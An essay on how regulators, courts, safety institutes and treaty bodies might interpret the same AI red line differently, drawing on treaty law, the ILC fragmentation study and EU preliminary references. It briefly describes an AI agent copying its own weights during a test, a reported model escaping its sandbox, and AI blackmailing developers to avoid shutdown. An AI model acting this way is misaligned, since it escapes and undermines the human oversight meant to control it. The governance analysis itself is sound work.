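# Fragmentation when several bodies interpret the same AI red line

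## What an AI red line is and what international lawyers mean by fragmentation

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that those who set it consider unacceptable in all circumstances. Proposed red lines cover nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Several bodies may have to decide separately what a red line covers: national regulators, courts, safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to prohibit them) and, where states have concluded a treaty, a body under that treaty. Often no higher body exists to choose between their answers. International lawyers use the term "fragmentation" for the wider splitting of law into separate rules and institutions that may give different answers to the same question.

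More than 300 public figures, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, sort red lines into two groups. Lines on uses limit what people and organisations may do with AI, such as handing it authority over a nuclear launch. Lines on behaviours limit what AI systems may do or be able to do, such as replicating without authorisation or leaving their operators unable to switch them off. The organisers endorse no particular wording and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

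Because a red line is absolute, its wording matters more than usual. Under an ordinary regulation, a developer can often argue that a system's benefits justify its risks. A red line rules out that argument, so a developer who wants an exception has to dispute what the wording means and argue that it does not cover the case.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* envisages enforcement by several bodies, since no single global authority for AI exists. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national governments would write them into domestic law and license advanced systems, and an international technical body would verify compliance. Each body would have to interpret the prohibitions to do its work. The organisers do not say who would settle a disagreement about what a prohibition means.

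### Facts, meaning and application

One of the Call's examples is a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Suppose a developer gives an AI agent general permission to manage its servers. During a test, the agent copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a second machine. An interpreting body would have to complete three tasks before ruling on whether this violated the ban.

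Safety institutes, auditors and developers run experiments to establish the facts, such as whether the agent really copied itself, how often, and with which safeguards switched off. In their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) put the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a line. Evidence can also come from harm that has already happened. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts call for incident monitoring to supply the empirical basis for refining and enforcing red lines.

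Someone must also interpret the rule. Measuring the agent cannot settle whether "capable" covers an ability that appears only under test conditions, or whether general permission to run servers amounts to "explicit" authorization to replicate.

Applying a rule means deciding, from its meaning and the facts, whether a particular developer broke it with a particular model. Nobody can apply a rule without first having some understanding of its scope, a point made at the start of the chapter on treaty interpretation in Dörr and Schmalenbach's legal commentary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012).

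Two regulators can disagree over any of these tasks, and the remedy depends on which task is in dispute. If they disagree about how often the agent copied itself, they can repeat the test, but further testing will not settle a dispute over what "explicit" means. In practice the tasks overlap. An institute that removes a model's safeguards before testing it, and then offers the score as evidence on the ban, has already assumed that "capable" refers to what the model can do without safeguards. A regulator that relies on the score adopts that reading too, even if the institute has no power to prohibit anything.

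### How lawyers interpret a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, set out how treaties are to be interpreted. International courts also treat these articles as customary law, so they matter even for the United States, which has never ratified the Convention.

Article 31 opens with the general rule that an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Capable" ordinarily means having an ability, whether or not anyone uses it, which favours a broad ban in the server example.

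"Context" is a technical term here that covers the treaty's whole text, including its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty's conclusion, and any instrument that some parties made in that connection and the others accepted. If the parties had attached an annex with a standard test for self-replication, it would strongly affect how an interpreter reads "capable". The treaty's purpose would support the broad reading if the preamble mentions only keeping AI under human control. If the preamble also protects safety research, an interpreter has a reason to leave laboratory tests outside the ban.

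Article 31(3) then adds three things that the interpreter must take into account together with the context:

- a subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application;
- subsequent practice in applying the treaty, if it establishes the parties' agreement on the meaning;
- any other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

The condition on practice is demanding. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* records that in 2014 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law, was considering draft conclusions under which such practice must reflect a common understanding among the parties. If American, Chinese and European regulators each apply a red line consistently, but each in a different way, their conduct does not establish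 a common understanding. An interpreter can then use it as a supplementary aid at most, even though this is when guidance from the parties would help most. Under the last paragraph of Article 31, a term carries a special meaning if the parties so intended.

Drafting history ranks below the primary means of interpretation in Article 31. Le Bouthillier (2011), in *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, contrasts those means with the supplementary means in Article 32, which include the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use supplementary means to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A negotiator's remark that "capable" excluded laboratory tests would therefore be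 much more useful to a regulator who already found the word ambiguous than to one who found it clear.

Article 33 covers treaties with authentic texts in several languages. Each text carries equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the texts differ in meaning and Articles 31 and 32 do not remove the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. UN treaties commonly have six authentic texts, including Chinese, English and Russian, so a red line in such a treaty could differ slightly between languages from the start.

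These articles give interpreters a common list of materials but do not fix the weight of each item. Georg Nolte, then Special Rapporteur on subsequent agreements and practice, told the International Law Commission that Articles 31 and 32 prescribe no hard and fast rules but require the interpreter to consider different means of interpretation. Two regulators can follow the procedure in good faith and still disagree about the server example.

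### The MOX Plant dispute

Applying the same articles to identical words can produce different results when the words appear in different treaties. Fragmentation scholars often illustrate this with a dispute over a plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, for making mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a reactor fuel that contains plutonium. The British government authorised the plant in October 2001, and Ireland, across the Irish Sea, feared radioactive discharges, accidents and terrorist attacks.

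Ireland objected under more than one treaty. It brought an arbitration under the OSPAR Convention, a regional treaty on the North-East Atlantic, to obtain information about the plant's economic justification. It began another under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea over pollution, environmental assessment and the duty to cooperate. According to the United Kingdom, Ireland had also announced proceedings under the European Community and Euratom treaties. Before the law-of-the-sea arbitration panel was in place, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, to halt the plant.

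The United Kingdom replied that the dispute belonged under the OSPAR and European procedures. It relied on Article 282 of the Law of the Sea Convention, under which another binding procedure replaces the Convention's own if the parties have agreed to send disputes about the Convention there. Ireland answered that its rights under all these treaties were cumulative and that it could rely on whichever it chose.

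In its order of 3 December in *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS agreed with Ireland on this point for two reasons. First, even if the rights and obligations in the other treaties were identical to those in the Law of the Sea Convention, they had a separate existence. Second, applying the rules of treaty interpretation to identical provisions of different treaties "may not yield the same results", because the treaties may differ in context, object and purpose, subsequent practice and drafting history. That list closely follows Articles 31 and 32. The Tribunal did not find the matter urgent enough to stop the plant, but it ordered the two states to exchange information, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution.

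Four and a half years later, however, the European Court of Justice ruled that the law-of-the-sea provisions Ireland had invoked formed part of the Community legal order and that the Court had exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute (Agence Europe, *Ireland has to settle differences over MOX nuclear plant with United Kingdom*, 2006).

The ITLOS reasoning suggests that negotiators cannot rely on copying one sentence into a treaty, a regional law and a bilateral agreement to avoid divergent readings of an AI red line, since each copy would acquire its own context and practice. But the reasoning does not justify divergence within a single treaty. If two bodies read the same article of the same convention differently, the context, purpose, practice and drafting history are the same for both, so at least one has to defend its reading on other grounds.

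### The Commission's study of fragmentation

The International Law Commission took up fragmentation when some lawyers feared for the unity of international law. It placed the topic on its long-term programme in 2000 under the title "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law". In 2002 it formed a study group under Bruno Simma and replaced "risks" with the milder "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion of international law". Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, took over as chair in 2003. According to the official history in the Commission's *Fragmentation of international law* (2022), the work ended in 2006 with two documents that have to be read together. The first is a long analytical study that Koskenniemi finalized (UN document A/CN.4/L.682). The second contains 42 short conclusions that the group adopted collectively (A/CN.4/L.702).

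Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, does not treat fragmentation as a malfunction. Trade law, human rights law and environmental law developed because people had different problems to solve, and he thinks it pointless to insist on formal unity among them. He thinks lawyers need techniques for relating one rule to another. He uses the MOX Plant case to introduce the difficulty, though he credits the passage on identical provisions to the arbitrators when it comes from the ITLOS order. He organises the techniques around four relationships between norms.

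The first relationship is between special and general law. The maxim *lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific rule because it usually fits the circumstances better and comes closer to what the parties wanted. The general rule seldom disappears as a result. In the Southern Bluefin Tuna arbitration of 2000, Japan argued that a specialised tuna convention of 1993 excluded the Law of the Sea Convention, but the arbitrators held that both applied. The second relationship is between earlier and later law, where the later treaty prevails if the parties are the same. The third is hierarchical. A few peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, invalidate any treaty that conflicts with them, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaty obligations. The last is between a rule and its "normative environment", meaning the rest of international law.

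This last relationship rests on the clause in Article 31(3) about other relevant rules. Lawyers call the idea systemic integration, meaning that an interpreter should read each treaty as part of the legal system in which states made it. Conclusions 17 to 23 of the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) set out the presumptions that parties refer to customary law and general principles on questions a treaty leaves open, and that they do not intend to act inconsistently with generally recognized principles. Other treaties matter most where the same states have joined them, so an interpreter of a ban on AI help with biological weapons would look to the Biological Weapons Convention. Later developments also matter if a treaty uses an open or evolving concept. The Commission's report cites the Iron Rhine arbitration of 2005, in which the arbitrators applied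 an 1839 treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands to the modernisation of a railway. Terms such as "self-replication" or "human control" would be open to the same kind of interpretation, and two interpreters could then also disagree about how much the meaning had changed.

These techniques apply only when there is a conflict, which Koskenniemi defines as any case where two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. Some lawyers confine conflicts to treaties on the same subject matter. He rejects this because labels such as "trade" and "environment" reflect the interest of whoever describes the treaty. An insurer may see a treaty on shipping chemicals as being about carriage, while an environmental organisation sees it as being about pollution. Others find a conflict only where a state cannot obey one rule without breaking another. Koskenniemi considers this too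 narrow as well, since one treaty may frustrate the aims of another without logically contradicting it. Under his definition, an AI prohibition could conflict with rules on trade, arms control or human rights, however its drafters had classified it.

Although he widens the notion of conflict, he limits the consequences by applying a strong presumption against it. Judges and diplomats first look for a reading that makes all the applicable rules compatible. The International Court of Justice applied this idea in the 1957 Right of Passage case, when it held that interpreters should in principle read a government's text as intended to comply with existing law. Conclusion 4 states the general principle that when several norms bear on one issue, interpreters should as far as possible read them as creating a single set of compatible obligations.

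Following the legal scholar Christopher Borgen, Koskenniemi writes that the presumption has a limit, because harmonization can resolve apparent conflicts but not genuine ones. He places this limit in the parties' will rather than in the texts, arguing that parties can harmonize anything if they want to. They may not want to because their interests are too far apart, or because a compromise would sacrifice the party with the weaker bargaining position. He also warns against using clearly formulated rights and obligations as negotiating chips. A red line is meant to be a clear obligation of this kind, and a compromise between a strict and a lax reading may permit part of what the drafters meant to forbid entirely.

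The conclusions are not binding. Koskenniemi told the Commission that they were "not in the nature of norms", and the General Assembly only took note of them in December 2006. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2902nd meeting* (2006) also shows a disagreement that bears on red lines. Constantine Economides, a member of the group, wanted states to encourage "positive" fragmentation, which strengthens a treaty rule, and to discourage the "negative" kind, which weakens it. Alain Pellet considered any such distinction subjective and essentially political. Economides was referring to modified rules, but his test is easily applied to interpretations. States would then encourage a stricter interpretation of an AI ban and discourage a laxer one. Pellet's objection would apply here too, because a regulator with the narrower reading can claim to be protecting research that the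 parties never meant to stop.

### The omitted problem: one rule, several readings

The Commission narrowed its study in two ways, both of which exclude the AI problem. In paragraph 13, Koskenniemi separates substantive questions, about how rules relate, from institutional ones, about which body has competence and how bodies rank. The Commission set the institutional questions aside because it thought the institutions themselves could best deal with them. Conclusion 28 is one of the few places where the group touched on them. It recommends negotiation first, then other means of settlement, with "special attention" to the independence of those means if the conflicting treaties belong to different regimes. Pellet told the Commission that he found the part about independence incomprehensible.

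Paragraph 48 contains the other exclusion. Koskenniemi writes that, strictly speaking, differing interpretations of the same general law by different institutions fall outside the study. He distinguishes the conflicts they cause from those between general law and a special rule, and between two kinds of special law. His example is the Nicaragua and Tadić judgments, in which two international courts set different tests for a state's responsibility for an armed group. He adds in a footnote that some commentators reconcile the judgments on their facts, in which case there is no conflict of norms.

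Koskenniemi was writing about general international law, much of it uncodified, whereas an AI red line would more probably be a written text. In both cases, though, two bodies apply one rule to similar facts and give it different meanings. Techniques for ranking rules help little here, because neither reading of "capable" is a more specific, later or higher law than the other. Systemic integration helps each interpreter reach a considered view, but each applies it alone, and nothing obliges them to reach the same conclusion.

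Koskenniemi leaves the problem outside the study but describes its harms in paragraphs 51 and 52. He imagines two institutions that interpret the law on title to territory differently, so that one assigns a piece of land to state A and the other to state B. Neither state can then be confident that others will recognise its official acts there. He concludes that divergent readings make the law less predictable, because people and states can no longer foresee how officials will react to their conduct. He adds that they lead to unequal treatment, because a person's rights depend on which body hears the case. A developer that trains one model for several markets could face both harms. It would not know whether a planned test is lawful, and it might be penalised in one country for conduct that a competitor carries on freely in another.

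Both harms concern those who are subject to the law. A red line exists mainly to protect everyone else, which Koskenniemi had no occasion to discuss. If every regulator adopted the same lax reading, developers would have full predictability and equal treatment, but the prohibition could still fail to protect people. Agreement among interpreters is therefore worth less when their shared reading defeats the purpose of the ban.

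In domestic legal systems, a higher court can resolve divergent readings on appeal with an authoritative ruling. International law normally has no such court. Koskenniemi says divergence need not always be a problem, which leaves room for the position he and Päivi Leino defended in 2002, that a plurality of institutions has value of its own. Where divergence is a problem, he sees two remedies. States can adopt new law that settles the question, or the institutions can coordinate their case law.

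For an AI red line, new law could mean an amended text, a binding statement by the parties of what the text means, or a final interpreter whose reading binds all other bodies. Coordination could mean that one regulator defers to another, that courts follow each other's judgments, or that authorities consult before they depart from a partner's decision. New law needs the agreement of states that may already be committed to opposing readings. Coordination can begin without a new treaty but lasts only as long as each institution chooses to take part.

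## Who interprets AI prohibitions today and where their readings already differ

As of December 2026, no binding global red line for AI exists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach a political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of the year, but with less than four weeks left they have not done so. Regulators, courts and testing bodies therefore mostly interpret their own jurisdiction's texts, which already differ in what they forbid, even where they use the same terms.

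### Red-line diplomacy in late 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand on 7 September 2026, when he told the Human Rights Council that the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should at a minimum unite around "agreed red lines", according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He wrote to governments and AI developers a week later, according to The New Indian Express's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

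Türk also offered something close to a test. In *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails developers to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One regulator could treat that escape as proof that the model was too powerful, while another could conclude that OpenAI had built a weak sandbox and that a better one would have held the same model.

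President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). On 29 September, he and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, so in practice each company interprets its own promises.

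Lawyers and researchers continue to propose alternatives. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders’ warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

Other proposals are more specific about institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft agreement, under which a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the verification of limits on research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and could pause development "if risks are unacceptable".

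A network with that power would have to decide what "unacceptable" means, so a technical body would become an interpreter even if its drafters did not call it one. The same would happen to the AI cooperation organisation that China proposed in July 2025 if states gave it authority to monitor compliance, as a post on Völkerrechtsblog recommends.

### The bodies that interpret prohibitions now

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it bans harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predictions of crime from profiling alone, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in schools, biometric categorisation that infers traits such as political opinions, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Some of these bans have exceptions; for example, police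 may use real-time identification to search for a missing person.

Article 5 contains no ban on help with biological weapons or on systems that escape human control. The EU handles those risks through duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet those duties.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5 of the EU AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibited practices, which state that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National courts hear challenges to the authorities' decisions, so different authorities and courts can interpret the same ban differently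 before the EU Court hears a case.

In the United States, the states do much of the interpreting. The attorneys general of Texas and California enforce their states' AI statutes, and after the Hugging Face incident, 15 state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Courts make the final decision on what a statute means, and federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous one. The federal AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

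In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads a group of ministries that both write and apply the rules for AI services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power.

Safety institutes coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but few can act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identified eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI models, and only the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot compel changes to them.

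The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only AI treaty drafted to bind its parties. It takes effect after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have agreed to be bound. The convention sets no red lines itself and leaves each party to draw its own. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

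A Conference of the Parties, made up of state representatives, may recommend how to interpret the Convention. States that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settlement. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the Convention's effect, and adds that its value also depends on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

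### Bans in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues tested whether national law provides material for a red-line treaty, as campaigners often assume. They studied twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence over how companies deploy them, including the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, extracted each relevant provision from the original text and asked outside experts to check the results. They found 101 instruments, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

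The researchers sorted prohibitions by target. A capability ban concerns what a system can do, however anyone uses it, a use ban concerns an application, and an outcome ban concerns a harmful result. They rejected the campaign's simpler division between behaviours and uses because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so nearly every ban would have fallen into one category. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans.

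The international debate has concentrated on capabilities because an evaluator can test for them before release, whereas a use ban normally becomes enforceable only after someone has misused the system. The institute that designs the test for a capability ban decides in advance much of what the ban means. Regulators and courts interpret a use ban later, in a case against a particular defendant.

The texts give little guidance, since none of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect and 56 per cent do not indicate who would notice a breach. Absolute bans, the closest match to a red line, do worse on detection, with 27 of the 39 specifying no way to detect a violation. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

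They also found the risk of losing control of an AI system expressed in four ways:

- Emirati ethics documents oppose systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- An assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines want human approval for critical actions that a system takes autonomously.
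- The EU's Code of Practice has developers commit not to proceed when their own risk process finds the risk unacceptable.

The agent that copied its weights to a second machine during a test would be treated differently in each jurisdiction. The Emirati wording would probably not cover it, because it hurt and deceived nobody. In New South Wales, it may well have exceeded a limit on self-replication. An Indian official would have to decide whether copying weights is a critical action, and in the EU the answer would depend on the developer's risk assessment.

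This is evidence that governments drafted their rules differently, not that they read the same text differently. Schwab and colleagues excluded court judgments, national-security rules and all American and Chinese law, and they recorded what instruments require rather than what authorities do. Their findings support the narrower inference that, if these governments joined one treaty, their regulators would bring different habits to it and have no shared threshold by which to correct them.

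### "Safety" in EU, US and Chinese policy texts

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the three largest AI jurisdictions, the EU, the United States and China, use the same vocabulary to govern different things. They collected laws, executive orders and strategy papers from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information, which ranges from −1 (the terms never appear together) to 1 (they always do), with 0 meaning that they appear together as often as chance predicts.

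In the EU texts, "safety" was most strongly linked to "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was most strongly linked to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). The terms with the best-connected neighbours were conformity assessment and the bodies that certify products in the EU texts, sectors such as education, employment and finance in the American texts, and generated content and its labelling in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the country's social and technical infrastructure, a difference they call "structural incommensurability".

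If they are right, a final interpreter would be less useful than its supporters hope, because the parties would be talking about different things more than disagreeing about what a word means. But word counts alone are not enough to show this. The corpus mixes a product-safety statute with executive orders and diplomatic initiatives, and such a statute will mention certification whatever its drafters think AI is. "Health" and "safety" appear together in the AI Act partly because the Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" throughout. The American texts include Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked.

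The argument is also weaker for a rule that names a concrete act. China, the United States and every EU member state have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and they do not need a common theory of AI to recognise a biological weapon. But a treaty that banned "unsafe" AI in equally authentic English and Chinese texts would have a mismatch from the start, because *anquan* is broader than the English term.

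### Social scoring in the EU and Texas

Social scoring shows how interpretations of a shared prohibition diverge as legislators turn it into law. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted, provides that AI systems should not be used for social scoring. China supported it while building a social credit system. The Recommendation does not define the term, so a government can endorse the ban and maintain that its own programme falls outside it.

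Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected" or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Texas borrowed much of this wording for its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, but its ban applies only to a "governmental entity" and only to systems used "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score".

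Under the Commission's guidelines, an insurer can be engaging in prohibited social scoring if it obtains a customer's spending data from a bank and uses AI to raise the price of life insurance, when the data has no bearing on eligibility. Texas's ban on social scoring could not apply to the insurer because it is a private company. Even a Texas agency that did the same could argue that it intended only to predict costs, not to assign a social score.

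The EU and Texas laws differ in a similar way on manipulation. Article 5 of the EU law bans manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, provided they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission accepts that a system can learn such techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. Texas forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A chatbot that learned by itself to persuade users to hurt themselves might therefore breach the European ban but not the Texan one.

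### An invented ban on help with biological weapons

The texts differ in all these cases, so some disagreement is unsurprising. The harder problem arises when several bodies interpret identical words, as they might with this invented treaty clause: "No party shall allow deployment of an AI model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon."

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Its staff use it every day and 40 outside biologists have access for a three-month evaluation, but the public has no access. A safety institute recruits volunteers with no training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles one stage of making a weapon. Everyone accepts the results: 10 per cent of volunteers succeed with only an internet connection, 12 per cent with the model and its safeguards, and 30 per cent with the model when its safeguards are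 removed.

| Body | "Deployment" | "Substantial" help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Release to the public | A large gain with safeguards on | Permitted |
| Safety institute | Any working use, including by the developer's staff | A large gain with safeguards removed | Prohibited |
| Court | Access for anyone outside the company | Help that would take a novice all the way to a weapon | Permitted |
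| Treaty body | Access for anyone outside the company | Any reliable gain over the internet, with safeguards removed | Prohibited |

The regulator can appeal to ordinary meaning, since people do not usually say that a company has deployed a product it is still evaluating. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, similarly does not count access as deployment if a developer grants it mainly for development or evaluation. The regulator counts the safeguards because they are part of what customers would receive, and it considers a gain of two percentage points small.

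The institute can find support for its reading in the AI Act, where "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. The institute removes the model's safeguards because users find ways around them and anyone who stole the weights could strip them out. Without safeguards, the model triples a novice's chance of success. The institute can publish this conclusion but cannot enforce it.

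The court is hearing a prosecution under a national statute that copies the clause. The court treats the biologists' access as deployment, but judges in many legal systems resolve doubts about a criminal prohibition in the defendant's favour. Success at one stage does not prove that a novice could complete the others.

The treaty body bases its reading on the prohibition's purpose, which is to prevent a catastrophe, and on the verb "allow", which puts the duty on states. A state that waited for proof of a complete weapon would be too late to prevent the catastrophe, so the body accepts a reliable gain at a single stage as enough.

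Existing practice would not settle the dispute over "substantial". Schwab and colleagues found human uplift tests, which measure what a model adds to a person's abilities, in only two instruments, the EU's Code of Practice and a statement of the British institute's methods. California's law uses another standard, "expert-level assistance" with such weapons.

The regulator and the court both permit the model, but their agreement depends on how the developer releases it. If the developer opened it to the public with the safeguards on, all four bodies would accept that it had been deployed, and their results would stay the same. If the developer published the weights instead, anyone could remove the safeguards. The regulator could then no longer rely on the 12 per cent figure and would have to prohibit the model, while the court would still permit it for lack of proof that a novice could finish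 the weapon.

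## Preliminary references and the case for one final court

The four bodies in the hypothetical dispute over biological weapons can keep disagreeing because none of them can bind the others. Supporters of a final interpreter would let a court send the two contested terms, "deployment" and "substantial", to a single higher court whose answer everyone must follow.

A single published meaning would remove the unpredictability and unequal treatment that Koskenniemi described, as it would for a shared rule on sales tax. With red lines, a misreading in one country can also endanger people in others. Most of the loss from a misread tax rule stays in the country that misread it, but if a lenient authority permits a model that helps novices make a pathogen, people everywhere are exposed, including those whose own regulators read the ban strictly. A state that accepts an absolute ban gives up something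 in return for protection from what happens abroad, and it gets that protection only if the ban means the same thing there.

A final court could still adopt a lax reading, which would then apply in every country. Supporters can reply that a court hears opposing governments, publishes its reasons and can correct itself in a later case, whereas a lenient authority may never have to explain why it did nothing. The EU has used such a court among sovereign states for more than sixty years.

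### How a reference works

Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows national courts to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law means and whether an act of an EU institution is valid. Any court or tribunal of a member state may send such a question, known as a preliminary reference, if it considers the answer necessary to give judgment. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must send it.

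Regulators generally cannot use the procedure. The CJEU considers whether a body has a basis in law, is permanent and independent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides and applies rules of law. An authority that enforces a prohibition does not normally qualify, and neither does a safety institute. In the invented dispute, only the court could ask the CJEU what "deployment" means, and the regulator and the institute would have to wait for a lawsuit.

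The national judge drafts the questions and, as Petrić (2024) notes, may propose answers to them. The national case stops until the CJEU rules, although the judge can order protective measures in the meantime, according to training material from the European Institute of Public Administration. Governments and the European Commission may submit observations. In some cases an advocate general, a member of the CJEU who does not vote on the judgment, first publishes a non-binding opinion.

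The CJEU answers the question of law and returns the case. The CJEU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) explains that the national court then decides the case in accordance with the ruling, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. In the invented dispute, the CJEU might rule that evaluators must measure "substantial" help with the safeguards removed. The national court would then decide whether a rise from 10 to 30 per cent was substantial. Uniformity depends on how detailed the ruling is. If it set no threshold, the next court could find that the same rise was not substantial.

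The CJEU also refuses to give abstract advice. On 19 November 2026, it rejected questions from a Viennese court in a case where a company that funds gamblers' lawsuits was suing its legal adviser. The adviser had told the company that a Maltese gambling law plainly violated EU law and would not stop it, but a Maltese court then applied the law. According to the CJEU's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026), the Viennese court did not need the answers to decide the claim.

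In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's copyright case over Google's Gemini chatbot, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) likewise considered two of the four questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

A developer unsure whether a planned model would cross a red line cannot ask the Court of Justice directly. Someone must first bring a real dispute that depends on the answer, which is a serious limitation when the ban is meant to prevent something irreversible.

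### Exceptions to the duty to refer

Since the CJEU decided *CILFIT* in 1982, the duty of last-instance courts to refer questions to it has had three exceptions. A court need not refer a question if the answer could not affect the outcome, if the CJEU has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The last exception, known as *acte clair*, carries the greatest risk of divergence because judges in two countries can each find a different reading obvious.

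Advocate General Michal Bobek urged the CJEU to relax these exceptions in Consorzio Italian Management, but the Court largely kept them in its 2021 judgment (*In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust?*, Verfassungsblog, 2021). *Cilfit Still Fits* identifies two visible changes in the judgment: a slightly revised test of obviousness and a new duty on last-instance courts to give reasons when they do not refer.

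That duty affected the immigration chamber of the Dutch Council of State, which gave 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85 per cent of them with only summary reasons. In March 2026, the CJEU's *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) ended the use of a bare formula where a party has relied on EU law. The Dutch judges must now give specific and concrete reasons why an exception applies, even if nobody asked for a reference, though they may adopt a lower court's reasons. If they rely on obviousness, they must consider the risk of divergent case law and say why they are convinced that the CJEU and other last-instance courts would find the matter equally obvious, but they do not have to prove this in detail.

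*Acte clair* would be hard to invoke for a contested AI prohibition. Once a German and a Spanish authority had published opposing readings of "substantial", a supreme court in either country would struggle to explain why its own reading was beyond reasonable doubt.

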